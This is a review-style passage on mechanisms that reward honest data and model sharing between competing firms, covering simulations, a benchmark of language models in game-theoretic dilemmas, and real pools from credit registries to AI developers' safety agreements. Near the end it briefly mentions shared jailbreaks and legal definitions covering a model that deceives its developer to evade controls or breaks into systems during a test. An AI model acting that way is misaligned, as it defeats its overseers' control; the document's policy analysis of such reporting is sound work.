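| Arrangement | Quality of the weaker model | Quality of the stronger model | Weaker firm's revenue | Stronger firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.40 | 0.80 | 16 | 131 |
| Both share fully | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the weaker firm helps | 0.40 | 0.90 | 18 | 158 |
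| Negotiated improvement | 0.42 | 0.90 | 18 | 154 |

The weaker firm gains by helping only its rival because the wider gap in quality lets the stronger firm raise its price. The weaker firm's cheaper model then becomes more attractive to customers who care less about accuracy.

The last row is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two firms' gains. Werner and colleagues designed a training procedure that reaches it without either firm losing revenue in any round. The firms never exchange records. Instead, each tests the other's model on its own data and reports how to improve it. A round has three steps:

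1. The stronger firm improves its model with the weaker firm's help.
2. The procedure calculates how much the weaker model can improve before the stronger firm's revenue falls below its level in the previous round.
3. The weaker firm improves its model with the stronger firm's help, up to that limit.

The procedure reaches the bargaining solution unless the weaker model already exceeds its quality there.

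Werner and colleagues assume that both firms exchange information honestly, and they include no check that the firms do. In their market, the weaker firm has a reason to be honest in step 1, because its revenue rises with the quality of its rival's model. The stronger firm has a reason to cheat in step 3, because it earns 158 instead of 154 if it accepts help and sends back useless advice.

### A contract that gives every firm the same percentage gain

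Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, consider whether firms will lie about how much data they have. In their market, prices are fixed and customers tend to choose firms with more accurate models. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by its precision, the chance that a visiting customer accepts its offer.

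Their contract gives the firm with the most data all the firms' records. Each other firm gets just enough records to raise its precision by the same percentage. The firms' relative market shares therefore stay the same, and all their profits rise by the same percentage. The contract is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other division of the records would make one firm better off without making another worse off. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a contract is Pareto-optimal exactly when at least one firm receives all the data.

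Suppose firm A has 3,000 records and firm B has 1,000, a firm with n records has a precision of n/(n + 1,000), and market shares are proportional to precision:

| Arrangement | Genuine records A ends up with | Genuine records B ends up with | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| Both share everything | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Equal-gain contract | 4,000 | 1,143 | 0.480 | 0.213 |
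| Equal-gain contract, but A hides 1,000 records | 4,000 | 1,286 | 0.470 | 0.232 |
| Equal-gain contract, but B hides 500 records | 3,500 | 1,028 | 0.471 | 0.200 |

Full sharing is also Pareto-optimal and produces the highest total profit, but A would refuse it. Under the equal-gain contract, both firms gain 6.7%. Either firm does worse if it hides records. If A hides some, its lead looks smaller than it is and the contract gives B more help. If B hides some, it gets fewer records back.

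Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm does best by declaring all its records, whatever the others declare, as long as each extra record improves precision by no more than the one before. Rounding to whole records can leave a small incentive to cheat. In one of their examples, where every firm has at least 100 records, cheating is worth at most 0.06% of profit.

They also tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms, each of which used its share to train a model that predicts what kind of hotel a customer will book. According to their profit formula, the contract raised profits by 8% to 68%. The gains were larger when the prediction task was harder and when the firms had similar amounts of data. The measured learning curves did not fully meet the theorem's condition, so Colin-Mourre and colleagues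 searched for profitable ways to hide data. A firm that hid data alone could gain at most 0.04%, and when two firms hid data at once, one of them could gain up to 1.4%.

The proof of honesty covers only firms that declare too little. Colin-Mourre and colleagues argue that firms cannot declare too much if they have to hand their records to a trusted central pool, and they leave other arrangements open. But a pool that only counts records will also count invented ones. If B adds 2,000 invented records to its 1,000 real ones, it appears to be as large as A, so the contract gives each firm everything the other has submitted. B ends up with 4,000 genuine records and a profit of 0.400 instead of 0.213. Even if A recognises and discards the invented records, its profit falls to 0.400, which is less than it earned without sharing.

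## What controlled experiments show

The theorems assume holders that reason correctly and data that fit the mathematics. Researchers have checked several of the mechanisms in simulations, where a program plays every holder and the experimenter decides how it lies. Four sets of tests cover most of the ideas:

| Test | Data | Holders | Permitted lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wei, 2020 | Images of digits, animals and vehicles | 2 | Changing up to half the answers |
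| Dorner and colleagues, 2023 | Handwritten characters, tweets | 3 in each round, drawn from a large pool | Adding random noise to updates |
| Clinton and colleagues, 2025 | Simulated numbers, written questions, photographs of flowers | 5 to 100 for text and images | Adding invented records |
| Sim and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated data, heart patients, a power plant, blood cells | 3 in the main tests | Withholding, copying or inventing records, adding noise to answers or inputs |

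### Changed answers

Liu and Wei tested Correlated Agreement, which rewards a holder for matching a peer's answer and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They trained two networks, each on 25,000 images, to read handwritten digits (MNIST) and then to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle in small photographs (CIFAR-10). Both networks read more than 99% of the digits correctly. On the photographs, the stronger network was right 77% of the time and the weaker one 62%. Both results were poor even for 2020, when good networks exceeded 90%.

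Each network then labelled 10,000 test images, and Liu and Wei changed a growing share of its answers, from none to half. They scored the answers against the correct labels and, separately, against the other network's answers. They also tried a score based on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as a model gives less probability to the label it is compared with. Over five runs of each setting, the scores mostly fell as the share of changed answers rose. Under the basic formula, the stronger network's score against the correct labels on the photographs would fall from about 0.67 to 0.30 if half its answers were spread evenly over the wrong labels.

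When a network swapped answers only within five pairs of easily confused labels and the mediator had no correct labels, the scores began to fluctuate above a misreporting rate of 35%. On the photographs, this may be because the peer confuses the same pairs. If both networks made all their mistakes within these pairs, independently of each other, the stronger network's score against its peer would fall only from 0.47 to 0.40 as it went from full honesty to swapping half its answers. Each extra 5% of swapped answers would lower the score by about 0.007, roughly as much as chance moves an average over 10,000 images.

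Liu and Wei also simulated a population in which 30% of the participants were hostile, using a standard attack program to corrupt the comparison labels. On the digits, lying still lowered the score. On the photographs, the score generally fell as lying increased, but it often fluctuated. Liu and Wei attribute this to the weaker networks and the poor comparison labels, since a false answer is more likely to match a label that is itself false. Their theorem about dishonest peers covers only two labels, so the argument for ten labels depends on the simulation, which gives only weak support on the harder photograph task.

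### Noise from competitors

Dorner and colleagues tested their charge for updates that differ from the average on neural networks, which their theorem does not cover. In one task, they treated each of 3,597 people who had handwritten characters as a data holder. In each of 10,650 rounds, three randomly drawn writers sent updates to a network that was learning to read the characters. A third of the writers added random noise to their updates. In another task, the data holders were Twitter users and the network classified the sentiment of tweets. Without noise, accuracy reached 86% on the characters and 68% on the tweets.

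A player's reward was the final model's cross-entropy on test data, minus the player's payments. Players therefore gained only by making the model worse and didn't value their own accuracy, which makes them more hostile than the competitors in the theory. Without charges, noise at level 9 raised the loss on handwriting by 0.042, and noise at level 5 raised the loss on tweets by 0.079. With a large enough charge, the noisy group did best in both tasks by adding almost no noise. This was a hard test for the charge, because each noisy writer got credit for damage that about 1,200 writers had caused together, which was far more than a writer would have gained by adding noise alone.

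The charge should also stay low for honest players with unusual handwriting. When Dorner and colleagues quadrupled a charge that was high enough to deter noise at level 9, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 over the whole training run, about a seventh of the damage the noise could do. On tweets, the corresponding payment was 0.034 at the highest charge tested, more than two fifths of the damage. These payments are averages over ten runs, so a player could owe more in a single run. Each writer also took part in only about nine rounds, whereas a bank in a pool of three would take part in every round, so the payments are a poor guide to what a bank would owe.

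When the mediator used the median of the updates, a given amount of noise did less harm, but the noisy group could do as much damage as before by adding more. The charge still deterred noise in this case. Some of the handwriting runs broke down numerically at noise levels above 6, so the results at those levels are less reliable. A year later, Chakarov and colleagues let the dishonest holder exaggerate its updates instead, and found that payments could deter this too.

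### Invented records

Text and image generators now let a holder invent whole datasets cheaply. The mechanism of Clinton and colleagues penalised a holder for padding its records with generated ones, but so did three standard methods. Dividing the average loss with fakes by the average loss for honesty gives a rough measure of how clearly each method separated the two:

| Method | 500 questions | 2,500 questions | 1,000 photographs |
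|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and colleagues' version without a prior | 3.7 | 17 | 16 |
| Standard Cramér–von Mises test | 5.6 | 20 | 31 |
| Difference between the averages | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Largest gap between the distributions | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

For the written questions, every method worked better when the holders had more records. The standard Cramér–von Mises test detected these fakes most clearly, so the experiments with text and images give no practical reason to replace it. Support for the new mechanism comes from its theorems and from simpler simulations in which the standard methods fail.

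One of those simulations uses yes-or-no records whose true rate is more often near one half than near 0 or 1. Suppose a holder has ten records and eight of them are yes. Given the common knowledge about likely rates, the holder's best estimate is 10/14, or 0.71, although its records average 0.80. If it adds two invented yes records and two invented no records, its records also average 0.71. A method that compares raw averages will tend to reward the holder for adding the fakes. The version of Clinton and colleagues' mechanism that uses a prior already adjusts for these likely rates, so the fakes push the estimate too far, to 0.67, and raise the holder's expected loss.

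In another simulation, with normally distributed data, the holder inserted invented points between its real ones. Only the method based on the largest gap rewarded this. A mediator that tried only one kind of fake on one kind of data could easily choose a method that another kind of fake would beat.

### When the mediator's model is wrong

The tests in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* cover the widest range of lies. A mediator scores three holders' data by how well they predict hidden cases. One holder either tells the truth or uses one of five lies:

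- It submits only half its records.
- It submits three copies of every record.
- It corrupts some of the answers, for instance by changing 5% of the patients' diagnoses.
- It adds noise to the inputs, such as blood pressure.
- It adds false records that lie outside the range of its real ones.

With the simulated data, the 990 heart patients and the 9,568 power plant records, holders earned the most on average by being honest. This was true for every size of hidden set tested, and whether the mediator paid each holder for its own data alone or used the Shapley value to account for overlap. Smaller hidden sets made the payments more variable, so a liar could more easily come out ahead by luck in a single settlement.

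On the blood cell data, submitting three copies of every record earned a data holder slightly more than reporting truthfully. The mediator's model started out very uncertain, and Sim and colleagues explain that the copies reduced this uncertainty. Extra confidence can raise the score when the model already predicts the hidden cases well.

The opposite error, assuming too little noise, can make withholding profitable. Sim and colleagues added noise to the answers in the hidden set while the mediator's model still assumed little. Small amounts did not matter, but with enough noise, the holder earned more by submitting half its records or corrupting its answers, because vaguer predictions were penalized less when they were wrong.

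A small calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a holder has four measurements of an unknown mean, each with variance 1. The mediator uses whatever the holder submits to predict one hidden measurement, and pays by the logarithmic rule. Its model assumes that the hidden measurement also has variance 1. Leaving out a constant, the average scores are:

| What the holder submits | Hidden measurement has variance 1, as assumed | Hidden measurement has variance 4 |
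|---|---|---|
| All four measurements | −0.61 | −1.81 |
| Two of them | −0.70 | −1.70 |
| One of them | −0.85 | −1.60 |

Every extra measurement raises the score if the assumption is right. If it is wrong, each one makes the mediator's already overconfident prediction even more so, and the holder does best by submitting as little as possible. Even a holder that only suspects this kind of error has a reason to withhold measurements.

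Sim and colleagues found similar failures when the hidden cases followed a very different formula from the holders' data, and when another holder added a lot of noise to its records. Honesty remained the best strategy under modest errors of both kinds. When they capped the reward at 0.06 in the simulated task, a holder earned as much with three copies of every record as it did by being honest.

Holders also earned the most by being honest in the same three tasks when the mediator had no hidden cases and scored them on one another's records. But when one holder added false records, the two honest holders' rewards fell as well, because the mediator scored them partly on those records. A holder that cares only about its own reward has no reason to add false records, but a competitor might accept a smaller reward if its rivals lose more.

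### What a falling score can establish

In all these simulations, the experimenters chose which lies to test. A falling score shows that a particular lie does not benefit the holder, given those data and those other holders, but a different lie might. Sim and colleagues found the blood-cell result only because they happened to test copying and to include that dataset. Liu and Wei changed answers at random, so they did not test deliberate copying of the peers' mistakes.

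An experiment can refute the claim that honesty is always best by finding one profitable lie, but it can't prove the claim, however many unprofitable lies it tests. A systematic search, such as Colin-Mourre and colleagues' search for profitable ways to hide hotel bookings, gives stronger evidence than testing a short list of lies. Dorner and colleagues also searched, but only over the amount of noise. An experimenter could go further by training a program to maximise its payment and letting it find its own lies.

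### People as the players

People can think of lies that the experimenter did not, and Dorner and colleagues cite two experiments on human participants that had very different results. In one, *Trick or Treat* (Gao and co-authors, 2014), online participants played a repeated game under peer prediction. They learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing about what they had seen, even when the payment rule made some of these uninformative outcomes unattractive. Most participants were honest without peer prediction, so the payments meant to encourage honesty made the reports worse.

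In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger and co-authors paid forecasters for predicting other forecasters' judgements. These forecasters were about as accurate as those paid for predicting what actually happened.

The difference is probably due partly to how easily people could coordinate. Gao and co-authors' participants faced the same simple choice repeatedly, so they could settle on always giving the same answer. Forecasters estimating the probability of a political or economic event have no obvious default answer, so the easiest way for them to guess what other careful forecasters will say is to make a careful forecast themselves.

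Forecasters also draw largely on the same public information. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved in 2014 that rewarding agreement elicits what participants know in common, which may not be the truth. Common knowledge may be nearly as good as any individual's knowledge for a question about world events, but not when a hospital has found something new in its own records.

Data holders answer many different questions, as the forecasters did, which makes a constant answer less natural. They may also deal with one another for a long time and learn what is rewarded, like the players in the repeated game. But those players received their information for free, so they could be honest without spending anything, even with no incentive. A bank has to pay to collect data and train a model, so a flat fee would not be enough.

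### Language models as the players

Experimenters can also use language models as players, which lets them test far more situations than they could with people. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios in which two parties each choose between two actions. The language model GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from entries in a catalogue of AI risks and screened them for realism. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the scenarios by type of game without seeing the payoffs, and agreed on 26.

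In one scenario, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly. Each does better by deploying, regardless of what the other does, but if both deploy, both end up worse off than if they had accepted limits. This is one of 490 scenarios that are prisoner's dilemmas. Another 379 are games of chicken, in which neither side wants to back down but both suffer most if neither does.

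The same model usually played both sides. Across all scenarios, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time, but in the prisoner's dilemmas Claude 4.5 Opus scored 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 2%. The scores may not carry over to newer models, since all 15 models date from 2024 or 2025. Providers had already withdrawn two of them before Cobben and colleagues could repeat the runs.

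Cobben and colleagues then tried five mechanisms on six of the models:

- The parties exchange messages before choosing, without any obligation to keep their word.
- They sign a binding contract about what to do.
- They sign a contract with penalties for breaking it.
- They pay each other according to the actions they take.
- A trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each of them.

Without any mechanism, the six models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. All five mechanisms raised this share, by 3 percentage points for binding contracts and up to 31 for the mediator. The average gain per model ranged from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

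In the games of chicken, two of the mechanisms did harm. Both sides refused to back down in 6% of cases without a mechanism, but in 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that predicted the other side would back down often pressed ahead.

The mechanisms were only text added to the scenario, and no model was paid or penalized, so the results show how models react to a description of an incentive. The mediator may have had a large effect more because the models readily follow recommendations than because they weighed payoffs. Using the same model on both sides also made coordination easier. When different models were paired, the share of best outcomes was 6 percentage points lower on average.

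These games differ greatly from sharing hypotheses between data owners, because the players have no private data, train no models and report no findings that could be true or false. A closer experiment would give each model its own test results, let it decide what to disclose, and reward it using one of the scores that Liu and Wei or Clinton and colleagues studied.

Cobben and colleagues' tests of wording are relevant to how to announce such a reward. Adding explicit numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time. A payment rule has to include numbers, so a mediator dealing with language models would need to test the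 rule's wording as well as its mathematics.

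## What existing pools of models and safety reports show

In an experiment, the researcher knows which reports are false. In a working pool nobody does, so a successful lie leaves no record. Members have also usually chosen to join, so the holders with the most to hide may be missing. Five existing arrangements still offer some evidence on how honestly self-interested members report:

| Pool | Who reports | What they send | Who checks it | What they get |
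|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina's credit registry | All lenders, by law | Loan amounts, collateral and a rating for each borrower | The central bank audits a random sample every month | Other lenders' reports |
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies | Encrypted changes to a common model | Auditors checked the software, and each company its own data | The common model |
| Numerai | Anyone with a model | Predictions about shares | The stock market, within months | A payment, or the loss of a stake |
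| Cyber threat-sharing centres | Firms, often from one industry | Signs of attacks | Other members may recognise the same attack | Other members' warnings |
| US aviation safety reporting | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Accounts of errors and near misses | Analysts may telephone the reporter | Protection from some penalties |

### Banks that changed their ratings

A credit registry collects information about borrowers from all their lenders, so a bank can see how a new applicant has behaved elsewhere. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2017) studies what Argentina's banks did when they learned that rivals would soon see their ratings of borrowers.

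The banks rated each borrower from 1 (safest) to 5. A borrower's repayment record largely determined ratings of 3 to 5, but the choice between 1 and 2 was up to the bank. That choice is a learned judgement, which makes it a simple kind of hypothesis. It was also informative, since 21% of borrowers rated 2 defaulted within six months, compared with 3.6% of those rated 1.

Until 1998, the central bank collected all these ratings but shared only those of borrowers who were in default or owed more than $200,000 in total. In April 1998, it announced that from July it would also share the ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers, because CD-ROMs had made this cheap. For three months, the banks knew that rivals would see their ratings of these smaller borrowers but could not yet see their rivals' ratings. If a bank changed one of these ratings during that time, it could not have been because it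 had learned from its rivals' ratings.

Giannetti and colleagues compared 389 borrowers who owed between $150,000 and $200,000 with 1,375 who owed between $200,000 and $250,000. A recession should have affected both groups alike, but only the first group's ratings were about to become visible.

The banks had two opposite motives to lie. A bank that is a good borrower's only lender can charge more as long as its rivals don't know how safe the borrower is, so it gains from a downgrade. But if a weak borrower has several lenders, a bad rating may frighten the others into withdrawing their loans, so each lender gains from an upgrade. In the manuscript of December 2016, Giannetti and colleagues report evidence of both:

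| Borrowers | Change in rating | Average rate before the announcement | Extra changes in the three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1, with one lender | Downgrade to 2 | 1.1% | 3 percentage points |
| Rated 2, with several lenders | Upgrade to 1 | 16% | 8.9 percentage points |

The ratings became worse at predicting defaults, whereas they should have improved if the banks were only correcting errors before publication. The default rates of borrowers rated 1 and borrowers rated 2 moved closer together. The banks also did not upgrade weak borrowers who had only one lender, for whom there was no run to prevent. The downgrades came from local banks, which know their customers best, and were more common where borrowers had more bank branches to choose from.

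The false downgrades also worked. After July, foreign banks lent more to well-rated borrowers who had previously relied on one lender, but not to the downgraded borrowers, who became more dependent on local banks.

Monthly audits did not prevent this, because an auditor can check a loan amount against a contract but can hardly prove that a rating of 2 should have been a 1. Some ratings went up while others went down, so there was also no general drift to raise suspicion. Peer prediction would have worked poorly too, because a sole lender has no peer that rates the same borrower, and the lenders to a weak borrower all have a reason to lie in the same direction.

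The evidence is statistical, so it cannot show which ratings were false. Some of it is also fairly weak. In a simple comparison of borrowers with one lender, banks downgraded 3.5% of the first group and 0.25% of the second, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The study may also understate the problem, because it measures only the change the announcement caused. Giannetti and colleagues suspect that banks had already downgraded some borrowers in the second group, whose ratings had long been public, for the same reason.

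### Ten drug companies and one model

MELLODDY was a partly EU-funded project in which ten drug companies jointly trained a model from 2019 to 2022 to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. The companies' data, which they regard as trade secrets, included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules (Heyndrickx et al., *MELLODDY*, 2022).

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform, in which each company's network had two parts. A common trunk turned a molecule's structure into a list of numbers, and a private head used those numbers to predict the results of the company's own tests. At every training step, the companies combined their changes to the trunk by secure aggregation. They also applied an extra random mask, known only to them, that hid even the total from the server.

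The companies had good reason for these precautions, because anyone who saw a single company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had trained on a particular molecule. Differential privacy would have prevented this, but it would have reduced the models' accuracy too much. With masking, a company could still find out that one of the others had a molecule, but not which company, as long as no company joined or left the pool by itself.

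No rule gave the companies an incentive to be honest. Oldenhof and colleagues assume that the companies would follow the procedure even if they were curious about one another's data. They argue that a company that manipulates its data can damage its own model more than the others', so a company that wants a good model has no reason to do it.

This argument addresses sabotage better than withholding. Each company chose which tests to include, so it could have left out its most valuable ones, still received the common trunk, and later trained its private head on the tests it had withheld. The server received only masked numbers, so it could not have detected the omission. Masking also made it hard to measure what each company contributed. The one existing method that Oldenhof and colleagues think they could adapt has the companies calculate their own scores, so it would need a cryptographic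 check on their honesty.

All ten companies reported better models, though the gains were small. The joint model typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% at estimating how active they were. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the companies' own classification scores at 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. With the typical gain, a company that started at 0.70 would have reached about 0.712. Gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug.

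The joint models could also make confident predictions about more kinds of molecules. But *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former colleague of the project's leader, points out that most of the extra predictions were that a molecule would be inactive. In the third year, computing alone cost $1.189 million.

The benefits were also uneven. Companies that contributed a lot of data got little benefit, while those that contributed little got more, according to Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). The theory predicts this result when everyone receives the same model, and it gives large companies a reason to hold data back next time.

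TuneLab, a later platform run by the drug company Eli Lilly, interviews applicants about the rigour of their science before it admits them. By April 2026, it had accepted about 50 of more than 600 applicants. Interviews may keep out careless partners, but they don't change what a partner gains by withholding data after joining.

MELLODDY's results show that no company ruined the common model, but they don't establish whether every company contributed its best data, because nobody knows how good the model would have been if they all had.

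### Predictions backed by money

Numerai, a hedge fund, pays outsiders for predictions about shares. It gives everyone the same disguised market data, so only the contributors' models are private, and Numerai sees only the predictions. Unlike the drug companies' server, Numerai eventually finds out whether the predictions were right.

Numerai at first paid contributors according to how well their models fitted past data, and contributors could not lose money. This rewarded models that fitted past data closely but then failed in real trading. *Numeraire* (Craib, Bradway and colleagues, 2017) proposed that contributors stake a new cryptocurrency, NMR, on their predictions, which should make them reluctant to back models they doubt.

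Numerai's *Staking* sets out the current rules. Contributors lock up NMR until the scores are final, then get it back plus any gain or minus any loss. Numerai destroys the NMR they lose, so it does not profit directly from bad predictions. A model without a stake still gets a score but has no weight in the combined forecast the fund trades on.

For rounds that open before November 2026, the return on a stake in the main tournament is

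3 × CORR + 15 × MMC,

limited to between −100% and +100%. CORR measures how well the predictions match what shares did over the next 60 days, and MMC measures what the model adds to the combined forecast. Someone who stakes 10 NMR and scores 0.02 and 0.01 earns 21% and gets back 12.1. If both scores are negative, the same person gets back 7.9. Peer prediction penalizes a holder for a discovery that nobody else has made, but MMC rewards one if the market bears it out.

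Contributors have found ways to profit without being able to predict the market. Numerai used to pay a bonus to models that ranked high on its leaderboard. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes an attack in which a participant submits a highly variable model and a second one that predicts the exact opposite. Whatever the market does, one of the two is likely to do well enough to earn the bonus, while the gains and losses on the stakes roughly cancel.

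Numerai decided to abolish the bonus. A participant's blog post, *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination* (2020), warned that an imperfect version of the trick would be hard to catch and still somewhat profitable. It criticised Numerai's staff for penalising suspects at their own discretion instead of designing a system that removed the incentive.

From November 2026, Numerai plans to let a stake earn up to 200% but lose no more than 100%, which would create a smaller asymmetry. If two opposite models scored +150% and −150%, a contributor with 10 NMR on each would gain 15 NMR on the first and lose 10 on the second. The pair makes a net profit only when scores exceed 100% in either direction, which may be rare.

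Locking up the stake in advance solves one problem with the bets on correlated signals, which is that a holder might be unable to pay. But according to Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?*, Numerai used to cap the gain or loss in each round of its main tournament at 5%, because a single stake covered 24 overlapping rounds. In June 2026, it began moving to a separate stake for each round.

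The fund reported, in figures published by Markets Media, that it returned 25.45% after fees in 2024, its best year. This return is weak evidence on whether stakes make contributors honest, because profits also depend on how the fund trades and there was no comparable fund without stakes. A large stake may also reflect wealth or a taste for risk more than confidence. A good forecaster with little money has little influence on the combined forecast, and one who dislikes cryptocurrency may never join.

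### Warnings about cyberattacks

Companies may be more willing to share information about dangers than information that helps them win customers. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that drug companies in the eTRANSAFE project shared information from more than 10,000 safety studies. But a company that reports a cyberattack helps others while exposing its own weakness.

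After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries set up information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange signs of attacks, such as the internet addresses an intruder used. The centres can remove a member's name before passing on its report. If other members find the same address in their own records, that supports the report. If a member doesn't report an attack, the others have nothing to check.

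Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed the incentive to share in 2003, in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. A simplified version of their model has two firms, each of which would lose 100 in a breach. If a firm's own spending and what it learns from the other are together worth z, the probability of a breach is 1/(1 + z). A firm on its own spends 9, which cuts its expected loss to 10, for a total cost of 19. Now suppose each firm can pass on knowledge worth half of what it spends:

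| What the firms do | Firm A spends | Firm B spends | A's total cost | B's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 9 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| Both share | 6 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Only B shares | 4.5 | 9 | 14.5 | 19 |

Both firms gain if both share, but A gains more if it doesn't, because B then has to spend more on its own security and A benefits from what B learns. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that firms will free-ride unless something rewards them for sharing.

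Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose add competition for customers in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to larger firms and to firms whose products are more alike. Tsoy and Konstantinov's taxi firms, however, were more willing to share when their services were less alike. The results may differ because of what the firms share. A breach at one firm can put customers off a whole industry, whereas a better taxi schedule takes customers from a rival.

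The evidence on participation fits the free-riding model better. In 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security opened a free service that automatically passes signs of cyberattacks between organisations, and a law protected companies from being sued over what they shared. The news site Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 companies and other non-federal organisations received this information, but only six sent any. In 2024, the department's inspector general found that the amount shared fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022. Officials blamed the fall largely on one federal agency that had stopped contributing.

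These counts show which members sent something, but not what the members who sent nothing knew. Some may have detected no attacks worth reporting, and others may have preferred to warn a few trusted firms privately.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

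The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports as a neutral party. NASA's analysts read each report, telephone the reporter if they need details, and then remove the names.

Pilots who file reports get limited immunity in return. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the fine or suspension as long as the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been unintentional and not have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have a clean record for the previous five years.

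This reward does not depend on the report's content. NASA returns a dated receipt, and the FAA does not use the report itself to punish anyone, so a pilot gains nothing by distorting the account. But immunity matters most to pilots who expect to be caught. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude in view of air traffic control has a strong reason to report it, while one whose mistake nobody saw has little to gain except safer flying.

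In 2001, Denmark made aviation incident reporting confidential and protected staff from punishment for mistakes they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, published in 2004 by the Global Aviation Information Network, says that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Incidents themselves are unlikely to have increased that much in a year, so controllers had probably been leaving most of them unreported. Because confidentiality and immunity were introduced together, the figures cannot show which mattered more.

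NASA has received more than two million safety reports, but it warns users not to use them to measure how often a problem occurs. If reports of a problem fall by half, crews may be making fewer mistakes or reporting fewer of the ones they make.

Flight recorders can help distinguish the two. Many airlines routinely analyse recorder data, and in the United States they also pool some of it with names removed. If the recorders show ten unsafe approaches and the crews reported three, the airline knows seven went unreported. The comparison works only for events the instruments can detect, so a misunderstood instruction may leave no trace.

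## Could such mechanisms govern safety information among AI developers and their systems?

AI developers have no common instrument like the flight recorder, which airlines can use to check what their crews report. Each developer keeps its own records of what its models did and mostly decides for itself what rivals and the public learn from them.

### What developers pool now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, runs the main arrangement for pooling safety information. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three kinds of information it covers:

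- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- Capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. But it does not say how much they shared or who contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few members share most of the information, as in the American cyber-threat service. It also mentions no check that members share what they know and no penalty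 for withholding it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) discusses how such exchanges should relate to the law. It separates sharing, which is continuous and depends on trust, from incident reporting, in which a developer formally notifies an authority after a defined event. The brief recommends narrow definitions of what developers must report, and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding with other members triggers a legal duty to report it. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow definitions because they would have to file those reports, but pilots' early reluctance to report to their regulator supports the warning.

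### Reporting duties and antitrust law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

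The California definition is narrow. It covers catastrophic harm, and it covers theft of model parameters or loss of control if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such deception and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company's systems during a test without injuring anyone probably falls outside the definition.

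The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining them. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, so it is unclear whether a break-in would count.

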